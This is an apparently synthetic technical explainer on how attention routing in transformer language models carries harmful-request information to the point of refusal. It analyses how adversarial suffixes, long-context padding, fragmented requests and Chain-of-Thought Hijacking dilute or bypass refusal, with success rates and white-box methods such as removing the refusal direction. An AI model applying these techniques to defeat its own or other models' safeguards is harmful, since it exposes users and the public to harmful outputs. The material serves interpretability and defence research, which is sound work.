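# Attention routing as an attack surface for safety behaviour in language models

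## How attention carries information to the point of refusal

Attention is the part of a transformer language model that moves information between positions in a text. A chat model needs it to refuse a harmful request, because the model begins computing its answer at a position after the request, and only attention can bring the request's content there. An attacker who redirects attention can therefore weaken the influence of the request, or of the operator's safety instructions, without changing the model's weights. Experiments since 2024 have found such shifts in attention during several kinds of attack, but how much of the attacks' success they explain is still an open question.

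### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

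Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In this description, what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer deletes it.

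Each layer's attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on refusal, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual formulation, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the outputs. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed to a refusal.

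An attention head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. MLPs do not read across positions, so only attention can carry information from the start of a prompt to its end.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

To set where it reads, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each readable position by a matrix $W_K$, which gives a key $k_j$. The better a query and a key match, the larger their dot product, and the softmax function converts the dot products into attention weights:

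$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each query position sum to 1.

What the head writes depends on two other matrices. $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, the attention weights average the values, and $W_O$, the output projection, turns the average into something the head can add to the residual stream:

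$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The two halves separate cleanly. Once the weights are given, a source token's effect on the output depends on that token alone.

A head's part in refusal can therefore fail through redirection or corruption. A head might normally read the harmful request and write a push towards refusal. In redirection, new tokens with well-matching keys draw the attention weights away from the request, so the head writes content from the wrong place even though its matrices work as before. In corruption, the head still reads the request with the same weights, but something shrinks, reverses or deletes its output. A log of attention weights would reveal only the redirection. Some defences edit the attention pattern, which changes the positions a head reads from, and others edit the head's output, which changes how strongly or in what direction it writes.

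An attacker who can only add text still has some influence over both where a head attends and what information it moves, because every added token brings a key that competes for attention and a value that the head then passes on.

### Attention as a fixed budget

Because the weights sum to 1, attention is zero-sum: what one token gains, others lose. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, a study of redirected safety heads, put a number on the loss. Write $z_j$ for the score of token $j$, the quantity inside the exponential above, and $Z_{\text{orig}}$ for the sum of $e^{z_t}$ over all the tokens originally present. The original weight on token $j$ is then $A_j = e^{z_j}/Z_{\text{orig}}$. Now add some tokens whose exponentiated scores sum to $Z_{\text{adv}}$. The numerator for token $j$ stays the same and the denominator grows:

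$$A'_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{Z_{\text{orig}} + Z_{\text{adv}}} = A_j \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{orig}}}{Z_{\text{orig}} + Z_{\text{adv}}}$$

The factor is the same for every existing token, so it also applies to any group of them, such as the tokens of the safety instructions. It is always below 1, because exponentials are positive.

Suppose the safety instructions receive 8% of a head's attention, and the added tokens contribute three times as much to the softmax denominator as the original text. The original text's attention weights are then multiplied by 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. The safety instructions fall to 2%, the rest of the original text falls from 92% to 23%, and the added tokens receive the remaining 75%.

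A few new tokens can take most of an attention head's weight if their keys match the query well enough. For five new tokens to take three quarters of the weight from 200 existing ones, each would need an exponentiated score 120 times the existing average, which corresponds to a raw score about 4.8 higher than that of a token at the average. Six hundred new tokens with average scores would have the same effect.

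The identity is exact for one head with a fixed query and fixed keys. In a running model, the added tokens also change the queries and keys of later layers, because the positions after them attend to them in earlier layers. A token's influence on the answer also depends on its values, so losing a share of attention does not necessarily mean losing the same share of influence. Attention sinks, for example, draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, so a large weight does not necessarily mark important content.

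### The attacks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play. Others use an adversarial suffix, a short and usually meaningless string that the attacker adds after a harmful request to prevent refusal. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard automated method for finding these suffixes. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The victim is usually the user.

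Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can inspect every internal value, as anyone can with an openly published model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access is useful for more than finding better prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that someone running the model on their own machine can leave out the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the top of the conversation.

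The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Studies define success differently, so a 30% rate may represent quite different amounts of harm in different papers. Srivastava and Panda search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count a success when a refusal turns into compliance. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses a trained classifier to grade the harmful answer from 0 to 1 and counts grades of 0.65 or above as successes. Phrase matching is the weaker method, because a model may open with an apology and then comply, or decline without using any of the listed phrases.

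### How safety training produces refusal

A base model learns to continue documents by training on general text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest form of refusal training, imitation, the model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such a refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what is wrong with the particular request.

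Refusal spreads from the training pairs to new harmful requests because the model represents the requests similarly. It also spreads to normal prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small Qwen model's probability of refusing them reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

Preference training instead shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared it with plain imitation and with imitation of answers that first reason about safety, starting from the same base models. On one benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreaks, attacks on the Llama-3.1-8B base model succeeded 65.5% of the time. Plain imitation reduced that to 34.3%, imitation with reasoning to 6.7%, and preference training to 1.2%. All three methods also increased over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-looking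 prompts that the model turned down, from 6.0% to between 34% and 60%. Plain imitation increased it most. Preference training needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the training data differed slightly and the method may not account for the whole difference.

Models seem to be able to distinguish harmful requests before safety training. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found that individual MLP units linked to refusal were already active on harmful inputs in base models. In three of the four Qwen3 models they examined, safety training moved the unit's response from the harmful words themselves to the tokens just before the answer. *SafeEvo* (2026) likewise found a refusal circuit, the set of components that together produce refusal, in a Llama-3-8B base model. The circuit shifted gradually during safety training, and after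 several steps its overlap with the original was about 0.60, where 1 means identical.

### The last tokens before the answer

A chat template wraps each message in fixed marker tokens. A few of these tokens sit between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, where they close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Because they are the same for every request, any difference in the residual stream at these positions between a request for bomb-making instructions and a question about the capital of France must have arrived through attention.

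The model computes the first token of its answer from the final template token's vector. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Qi and colleagues in which safety behaviour was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer, so forcing an agreeable opening could weaken refusal.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in various models rely heavily on information gathered in the template region, the tokens that follow the request. They argue that this reliance makes the models easier to jailbreak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that deleting these tokens sharply reduces refusal. It also reports that internal vectors at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token cluster by whether the model will refuse. At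 that later position, harmful requests that the model is about to accept cluster with harmless ones. These results suggest that a representation of harmfulness forms by the end of the request and that attention then carries it into the template tokens, where it is used to determine whether the model refuses.

The template token that matters most varies by model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token immediately before the answer as the model's decision state for part of their analysis. But when they searched for the best position for removing refusal from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they chose the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the last. Researchers still measure near the end of the prompt. *Question, Then Affirm* (November 2026), for example, uses the final two prompt positions.

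### The refusal direction

Researchers need some way to tell how much refusal a vector contains, and most use the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compute it with simple averages. They run a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record the residual stream at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For each combination of layer $l$ and position $i$ they subtract the harmless mean $\nu$ from the harmful mean $\mu$:

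$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and five template tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors, one for each pair of layer and token. The selected vector is the one that works best on a separate set of prompts. Removing it should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and other behaviour should change as little as possible.

Removing the direction means scaling it to length 1, written $\hat r$, and subtracting from every residual stream vector $x$ its component along $\hat r$, so that $x$ becomes $x - \hat r (\hat r \cdot x)$. This suppressed refusal of harmful requests across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

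The direction connects refusal to the attention formula. Since head outputs add up, the amount of refusal that one head writes at the last template token $i$ is the part of its output that lies along $\hat r$:

$$\hat r \cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(\hat r \cdot W_O W_V x_j)$$

Each source token's contribution to refusal is its attention weight multiplied by how strongly its content would push towards refusal. If the weight on the harmful request falls to a quarter of its original value, so does the request's contribution. The total also includes whatever the added tokens contribute. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, score heads similarly, by tracing the refusal direction back through the writing half of each head.

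The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, and Arditi and colleagues allow that the vector might stand for harm or danger instead. Removing it is not always enough to make a model comply. On a standard set of harmful requests, a Llama-2 7B model without the direction complied 79.9% of the time when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default one. A Qwen model of the same size showed almost no gap.

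Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) recounts a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that cones of directions can control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to requests that lack necessary details, and found them clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet steering the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportions. A single direction is therefore still adequate for measuring whether a model will refuse.

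The refusal direction is a less reliable measure of whether the model has recognised harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a second direction that represents harmfulness. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of a harmless request along this second direction and asked whether the request could cause harm, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting the same kind of request along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". Some jailbreaks in the same paper weakened the refusal signal but left the recognition of harm largely intact. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppressed both before the answer began.

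### Three ways to test what a behaviour depends on

A shift in attention during a successful attack is only correlated with the attack's success. To test whether refusal depends on a given path or head, researchers interfere with it and see whether the model's answer changes.

Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero, usually by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the softmax. If blocking the path from the request to the template tokens ended refusal, refusal would depend on that path. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which used the method to study how models retrieve facts, warns that information may already have crossed in earlier layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues block a path in all layers at once, but information can still travel indirectly through positions in between. Knockout also increases attention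 to the tokens that aren't blocked, because each head's weights must sum to 1. If the blocked tokens held 60% of a head's attention, the weights on all the others grow by a factor of 2.5.

Head ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, the head's average output, or its output on another prompt, and leaves the rest of the model running. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, cautions that zeros push a model outside its normal range, so the loss of a behaviour may reflect general damage. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen heads is a sensible control.

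When ablation changes nothing, the result is just as hard to interpret. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same tendency for single heads over a million tokens of text and found it common in later layers but incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some apparent repair to heads that already oppose one another in the intact model, so deleting one side only reveals the existing opposition. A head can therefore matter in normal operation even if the model still refuses without it. Ablation also provides little evidence about redirection, because it removes a head's output, whereas a redirected head still produces output.

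Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but complies with a jailbroken version. In denoising, researchers copy a head's output from the refusing run into the complying run to test whether it is sufficient to restore refusal. In noising, they copy the head's output from the complying run into the refusing run to test whether the original output is necessary to maintain refusal. They can also copy only the attention weights, which isolates the effect of where the head attends.

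Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a neuron that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace" together, and an attention head that brings the neuron the word "Nobel". Noising identifies the words, the head and the neuron, since breaking any of them breaks the response. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head or the words' embeddings alone is not enough. Noising, however, can miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to trigger refusal, noising one of them changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time can miss both.

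## Long contexts that draw attention away from a harmful request

The simplest way to redirect attention is to surround a harmful request with other text, which leaves less of each head's attention for the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss of attention during several kinds of jailbreak and argued that it makes them succeed.

### The attention rate

Hu and colleagues divide a jailbreak prompt into the harmful request and the context that the attacker puts before or after it. For each head, they add up the attention weights that the last input position gives to the tokens of the request. Write $p_{\text{before}}$ for the total when the request stands alone and $p_{\text{during}}$ for the total once the attacker's context surrounds it. The attention rate is

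$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{during}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

A rate of 0.3 means that the request has lost 70% of the attention it had from that head. The rate doesn't reflect how much attention the head originally gave the request. It is 0.3 whether the head's weight on the request falls from 0.5 to 0.15 or from 0.01 to 0.003, although a head that gave the request 1% of its attention probably contributed little to refusal.

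The team used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and four open chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. They started with GCG because its adversarial suffix leaves the request intact, and compared attention rates at the start and end of the suffix search. The rates fell in all four models. In Gemma2-9B, the median over all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

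The suffix had the same number of tokens throughout, so length cannot explain this fall. For one head with a fixed query and keys, the attention rate is the factor $Z_{\text{orig}}/(Z_{\text{orig}} + Z_{\text{adv}})$ from the zero-sum identity. At a rate of 0.8, the added tokens' exponentiated scores sum to a quarter of the original text's, and at 0.3 they sum to 2.3 times the original text's. For such a head, the search increased the suffix's sum about ninefold relative to the original text's, which is equivalent to raising every suffix token's raw score by about 2.2.

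The other two attacks were AutoDAN, which automatically writes a new framing around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which adds dialogues before the request that show an assistant complying with harmful questions. Neither offers a clear path from a failing prompt to a successful one, so Hu and colleagues constructed one from finished jailbreaks. They masked a random share of the context with the placeholder "x" and left the request unchanged. A fully masked context represents the start of an attack, and an unmasked context represents the end. As they masked less, attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell.

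This path is artificial, and masking destroys the meaning of the context as well as its effect on attention. Suppose a role-play works because the model treats the request as fiction. Replacing half the role-play's words would ruin the fiction and also change the attention weights, so the two measurements would change together even if attention played no part in the jailbreak.

### The equal-length control

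Any added text lowers the attention rate, even a cake recipe pasted after a harmful request. With the recipe, the model may well still refuse. To attribute a jailbreak to slipping, a researcher therefore has to compare the attack with harmless text of the same length in the same place. If both lower the rate to 0.3 but the model still refuses when given the recipe, a rate of 0.3 is not enough by itself to cause a jailbreak.

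Hu and colleagues kept length roughly constant and found that attack text takes more attention than unfinished suffixes or strings of placeholders. Repeated placeholders may attract unusually little attention, which would exaggerate the contrast. The study did not include a fluent, harmless paragraph as a control, so whether one would take as much attention as the attack is unknown.

The same paper gives reason to doubt that attention slipping is enough for an attack to succeed. In a later baseline test on undefended models, the suffix attack succeeded 63% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B but only 11% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma2-9B, where attention fell to 0.3, also resisted well. Attention slipped in all four models, yet some of them still mostly refused. One possible explanation is that a median over all heads is a poor measure of the few heads that produce refusal. Comparing successful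 and failed suffixes of equal length, in the same model and the same heads, would be more informative.

The paper's evidence from defences has a similar weakness. Two existing defences that alter the prompt's tokens raised the attention rate and reduced attack success, but they also damage the attack text. Only the paper's own defence, Attention Sharpening, changes the attention weights directly.

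### What length alone does to refusal

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the equal-length comparison in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, but they measured behaviour and not attention. They filled the contexts of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens and then asked clearly harmful questions. The filler was harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a single pair repeated many times, ordinary prose, or meaningless Latin-like text. Harmless pairs weakened refusal about as much as harmful pairs did, and in Llama models they weakened it more. Total length mattered more than the number of examples.

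Dilution does not explain all of this result. The prompts in these comparisons opened with an instruction that gave the model a malicious role, so the filler was helping an existing jailbreak. Success peaked in fairly short contexts, fell as the context grew and rose again near the maximum, whereas it should have risen steadily if each added token simply took a little more attention from the request. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B also showed the opposite pattern, in which harmful examples worked and harmless ones did not. Attention weights sum to 1 in both versions, so the reversal must come from what the model learned in training.

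Models also differ in how they respond to length. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that safety declined steadily with context length in Llama 3.1 models, whereas in GPT-4o it dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then changed little. The contexts were passages related to the safety issue being tested, so their content may have contributed. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) instead added up to 200,000 random tokens to the tasks of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell far below its initial 80% or so, GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%, and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at the longest setting, so some of these changes may reflect a general breakdown.

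Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models, reported in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They hid harmful requests, word for word, at random places in the text of books, then added a neutral question that asked the model to use the inserted material. The 15 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An answer counted as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the request. On average, 100% of answers were safe with no filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens of filler and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the outlier, with only 55% of its answers safe with the longest filler.

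If a head spread its attention evenly over 64,000 tokens, a 20-token request would receive about 0.03% of it. For the request to receive half of the head's attention, each of its tokens would need a raw attention score about 8 higher than a filler token's. Since most models still behaved safely, either some heads give the request similarly high scores or refusal needs very little attention. In either case, padding a request with harmless text is by itself a weak attack on these models.

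Fu and colleagues had much more success when they split the request into fragments, none of which stated it in full. Safe answers fell to an average of 55% with no filler and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it, so splitting the request caused most of the drop. The drop does not seem to come from a failure to find the fragments. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, pieced together harmless objectives from similar fragments at least 95% of the time at the longest setting, but only 40% to 53% of its answers were safe when the objective was harmful. Attention can evidently combine the fragments without triggering a refusal.

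### Refusal dilution in long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps become part of the context, so an attacker can get the model to produce the distracting text itself. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. The prompt contains a long harmless puzzle with the harmful request worked in near the end, and the model may reason about the puzzle for several minutes. They tested the attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set, and compared it with three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

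| Model | Best earlier attack | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded every time against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to refusal dilution. They argue that tokens expressing harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal, while harmless tokens weaken it. After thousands of tokens about a puzzle, the harmful tokens receive such a small share of the model's attention that the signal is too weak to produce a refusal.

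The success rates cannot show this, because the attack does more than add length. Another model wrote each prompt, disguised the request as part of the puzzle and revised the prompt in response to the target's answers. A pilot study on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, came closer to isolating the effect of length. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. But the prompt also differed in the 80% condition, not only the length of the reasoning.

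The results for GPT-5-mini are less favourable to the dilution explanation. The attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort, a spread of four requests. If long reasoning caused most of the attack's success, the attack should have succeeded noticeably less often at minimal effort. This evidence is only suggestive, because the effort setting does not fix the exact length of the reasoning. The disguise may plausibly account for much of the attack's success.

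The better evidence for dilution comes from the model's internal activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-14B using Arditi and colleagues' averaging method. Removing this direction raised attack success on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured the refusal component, the part of the final token's residual stream vector that lies along this direction.

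Each prompt contained the same puzzle, followed by a harmless request, a harmful request or a harmful request disguised as role-play. The prompt was followed by the model's reasoning about the puzzle, cut to between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. Longer reasoning reduced the refusal component for both kinds of harmful request, mainly in late layers, and hardly affected it for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend more weakly up to 8,000 tokens.

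The researchers shortened the reasoning by cutting out its middle, which usefully kept the text immediately before the measurement the same. But they did not try equally long reasoning on other subjects, so the decline could come from length or from something about puzzles.

### Does attention explain the dilution?

To connect the weaker refusal component with attention, Zhao and colleagues used a different measure from the attention rate. They divided a head's attention on the tokens of the harmful request, $H$, by its attention on the tokens of the puzzle prompt, $P$:

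$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H} A_j}{\sum_{j \in P} A_j} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{j \in P} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio, so the zero-sum property alone does not change it. This avoids the equal-length problem, but the ratio therefore does not measure literal dilution.

The average ratio still fell by 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. Heads can only attend to earlier tokens, and the request and the puzzle both come before the reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have changed the keys of either. Either the attending position's query must have been different, or its greater distance from the prompt must have affected the scores. Some attention therefore moved from the request to the puzzle for reasons other than crowding. The shift is modest, and the measurement stops at 4,000 tokens, while the refusal component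 kept falling over a range more than ten times as long.

The team next chose 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most clearly as the reasoning grew. Ablating six of them weakened the refusal component more than ablating six random heads did. Heads from the earlier part of this range had a larger effect than those from the later part. These heads seem to support the refusal signal, but ablation cannot show that redirecting their attention weakens it. The researchers measured the effect on the refusal component and did not report whether the ablations changed the model's answers. A more direct experiment would restore the attention weights on the request in a run with long reasoning to their values in a run with short reasoning, then check whether the model refuses again.

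### Where reasoning models lose the refusal

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the answer. Later work suggests that refusal is normally weak there. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through their reasoning. They could tell harmful from harmless prompts at every point they sampled, though less easily in the middle. The layers added little support for refusal during the reasoning, then a great deal at the position just before the answer. The same increase appeared with reasoning switched off. A model with a weak refusal component partway through its reasoning may therefore still refuse at the end. This does not explain the decline with length that Zhao and colleagues found, but their finding would be more convincing if the decline persisted at the start of the answer.

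In ordinary use, a model's decision to refuse or comply often seems to be settled before there is any long reasoning to dilute it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal vector at the first reasoning token of four open models. The classifier predicted eventual refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. Forcing it to think for longer also made little difference.

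A reasoning model can lose its refusal signal without a long context. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. While these models read a harmful prompt, their refusal signal partly matched that of ordinary chat models from the same families, but it dropped abruptly at the first generated token. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, unsafe answers fell from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

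More reasoning can even help. On the fragmented requests with 64,000 tokens of filler, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. The model had to reason about what the fragments meant together, whereas in the puzzle attack most of the reasoning is about something other than the harmful request. The subject of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. None of these 2026 studies repeated the puzzle attack on newer models, so its near-perfect success rates have been shown only on models from 2025.

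## Adversarial suffixes that dominate the last tokens before the answer

An adversarial suffix has too few tokens to draw attention away from a request by sheer number, as a long context can. Its tokens need keys that match the right queries unusually well. Arditi and colleagues looked for this shift in attention in Alibaba's Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions through the model three times: alone, with an adversarial suffix that prevented refusal, and with a random suffix of the same length.

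The random suffix hardly changed how closely the residual stream at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. Under the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction contributed far less to refusal, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

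Length cannot explain the difference, but the experiment covered only one suffix on one model. It also showed that the shift in attention and the loss of refusal happened together, but did not test whether the shift caused the loss. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked on both problems.

### The suffixes and their universality

The team used GCG to produce about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a 26-layer chat model from Google. They had 741 harmful instructions to try the suffixes on, which makes about 890,000 possible combinations. They checked their main results on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

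The suffixes differed greatly in universality, which is how widely a suffix works across harmful instructions, including ones not used in the search. Universality matters to attackers because anyone can paste a universal suffix after a new request without running the search again.

The 1,200 suffixes came from about 300 runs of the search and include suffixes from intermediate steps as well as the final ones. The collection therefore ranges from weak suffixes to strong ones, which makes it possible to study what distinguishes them. Many of the suffixes are also very similar because they come from the same run.

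### Cutting the path from the suffix to the template tokens

In a suffix attack, the prompt consists of the harmful instruction, the suffix and the final template tokens, in that order. The suffix can influence the answer directly, when the answer tokens attend to it, or indirectly, when they attend to template tokens that have attended to it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. The model then almost always refused again.

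A sceptic could reasonably object that cutting attention to the suffix was bound to matter, because attention is the only way for information to move between positions. If no template token can attend to the suffix in any layer, nothing from the suffix can reach the last template token's vector, which determines the answer's first token. The instruction cannot pass on information from the suffix either, because it comes before the suffix. Apart from a gap in the position numbering, the model picks its first token as though the attacker had added nothing. If it refuses the bare request, it will almost certainly begin to refuse the request with the suffix too.

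Comparing the paths answers the objection. Every path the team cut was an attention path, but cutting the one from the suffix to the template tokens did much more to stop the attack than cutting the others. The suffix therefore has its main effect on the template tokens, before the answer begins, even though there are only a handful of them and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which can attend to the suffix.

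Ben-Tov and colleagues also repeated the knockout while forcing the answer to begin with agreement. This version answers the objection more completely, because the model can no longer open with a refusal and later tokens can still attend to the suffix directly. If the suffix only had to secure an agreeable opening, or if direct attention to it were enough, the attack should have survived, but it mostly failed. The suffix's effect on the template tokens must therefore also matter to the answer after its opening words. The researchers call the mechanism shallow because it is concentrated in the few positions just before the answer.

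Even so, the knockout does not show whether the attack depends on the suffix's content or on drawing attention away from the request. Knockout removes that content, but it also raises the weights on the unblocked tokens, which restores the request's lost attention.

An adversarial suffix might prevent refusal simply by drawing attention away from the request, or the attack might also depend on the suffix's content. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the attention weights from the attack and setting only the suffix's value vectors to zero. The request would still receive its reduced share of attention, but the suffix would contribute nothing to the attention output. If the model still complied, the loss of attention to the request would be enough to prevent refusal. If it refused, the attack would need the suffix's content too.

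### Restoring failed attacks

The knockout shows that the path is necessary for most successful attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether it is also sufficient. When they copied internal values in this path from successful attacks into failed ones, the failed attacks succeeded.

This result rules out the possibility that the knockout works merely by breaking something that every answer needs. Such damage can turn compliance into refusal or nonsense, but transplanted values would be unlikely to repeatedly turn refusal into a useful harmful answer by accident.

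Patching is weaker evidence about attention. Experiments on refusal in the template region found that the template tokens already carry the model's decision to refuse or comply, so copying values into them from a run in which the model complied may just transfer that decision. Copying values from a harmless request might also produce compliance, even without a suffix. The experiment therefore shows where the suffix acts, but not that it works by drawing attention away from the request.

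### The dominance score

Comparing suffixes requires a measure of how much each one controls what the template tokens receive. Attention weights are a poor choice because they leave out the values that a head passes on. This matters because suffix tokens are prone to become attention sinks, as *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports.

The dominance score measures contributions to the attention output instead. Take one layer and one template position $i$, and divide the tokens it can read into groups, such as the instruction, the suffix and the template. The contribution of a group $T$ is the sum of everything that the layer's heads $h$ bring from its tokens:

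$$c_T = \sum_h \sum_{j \in T} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V x_j$$

Adding up the contributions of all the groups gives the layer's whole attention output at that position, $y_i$. The dominance of a group is the part of its contribution that points the same way as the whole output, as a fraction of that output's length:

$$D_T = \frac{c_T \cdot y_i}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2}$$

The groups' scores sum to 1, so they work as shares. But a group whose contribution points against the total has a negative score, and the other groups' scores then add up to more than 1.

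A small example with one head and two-dimensional vectors shows how much a source's dominance can differ from the attention it receives. The third column gives what each source would contribute if it received all the attention.

| Source | Attention weight | Output at full attention | Actual contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.6 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
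| Suffix | 0.2 | (15, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.9 |

The total output is (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. The suffix therefore scores (3 × 3 + 0 × 1)/10 = 0.9 and the instruction (0 × 3 + 1 × 1)/10 = 0.1. The suffix determines most of the output and the first token contributes nothing, even though the first token has the largest attention weight and the suffix and instruction have equal weights.

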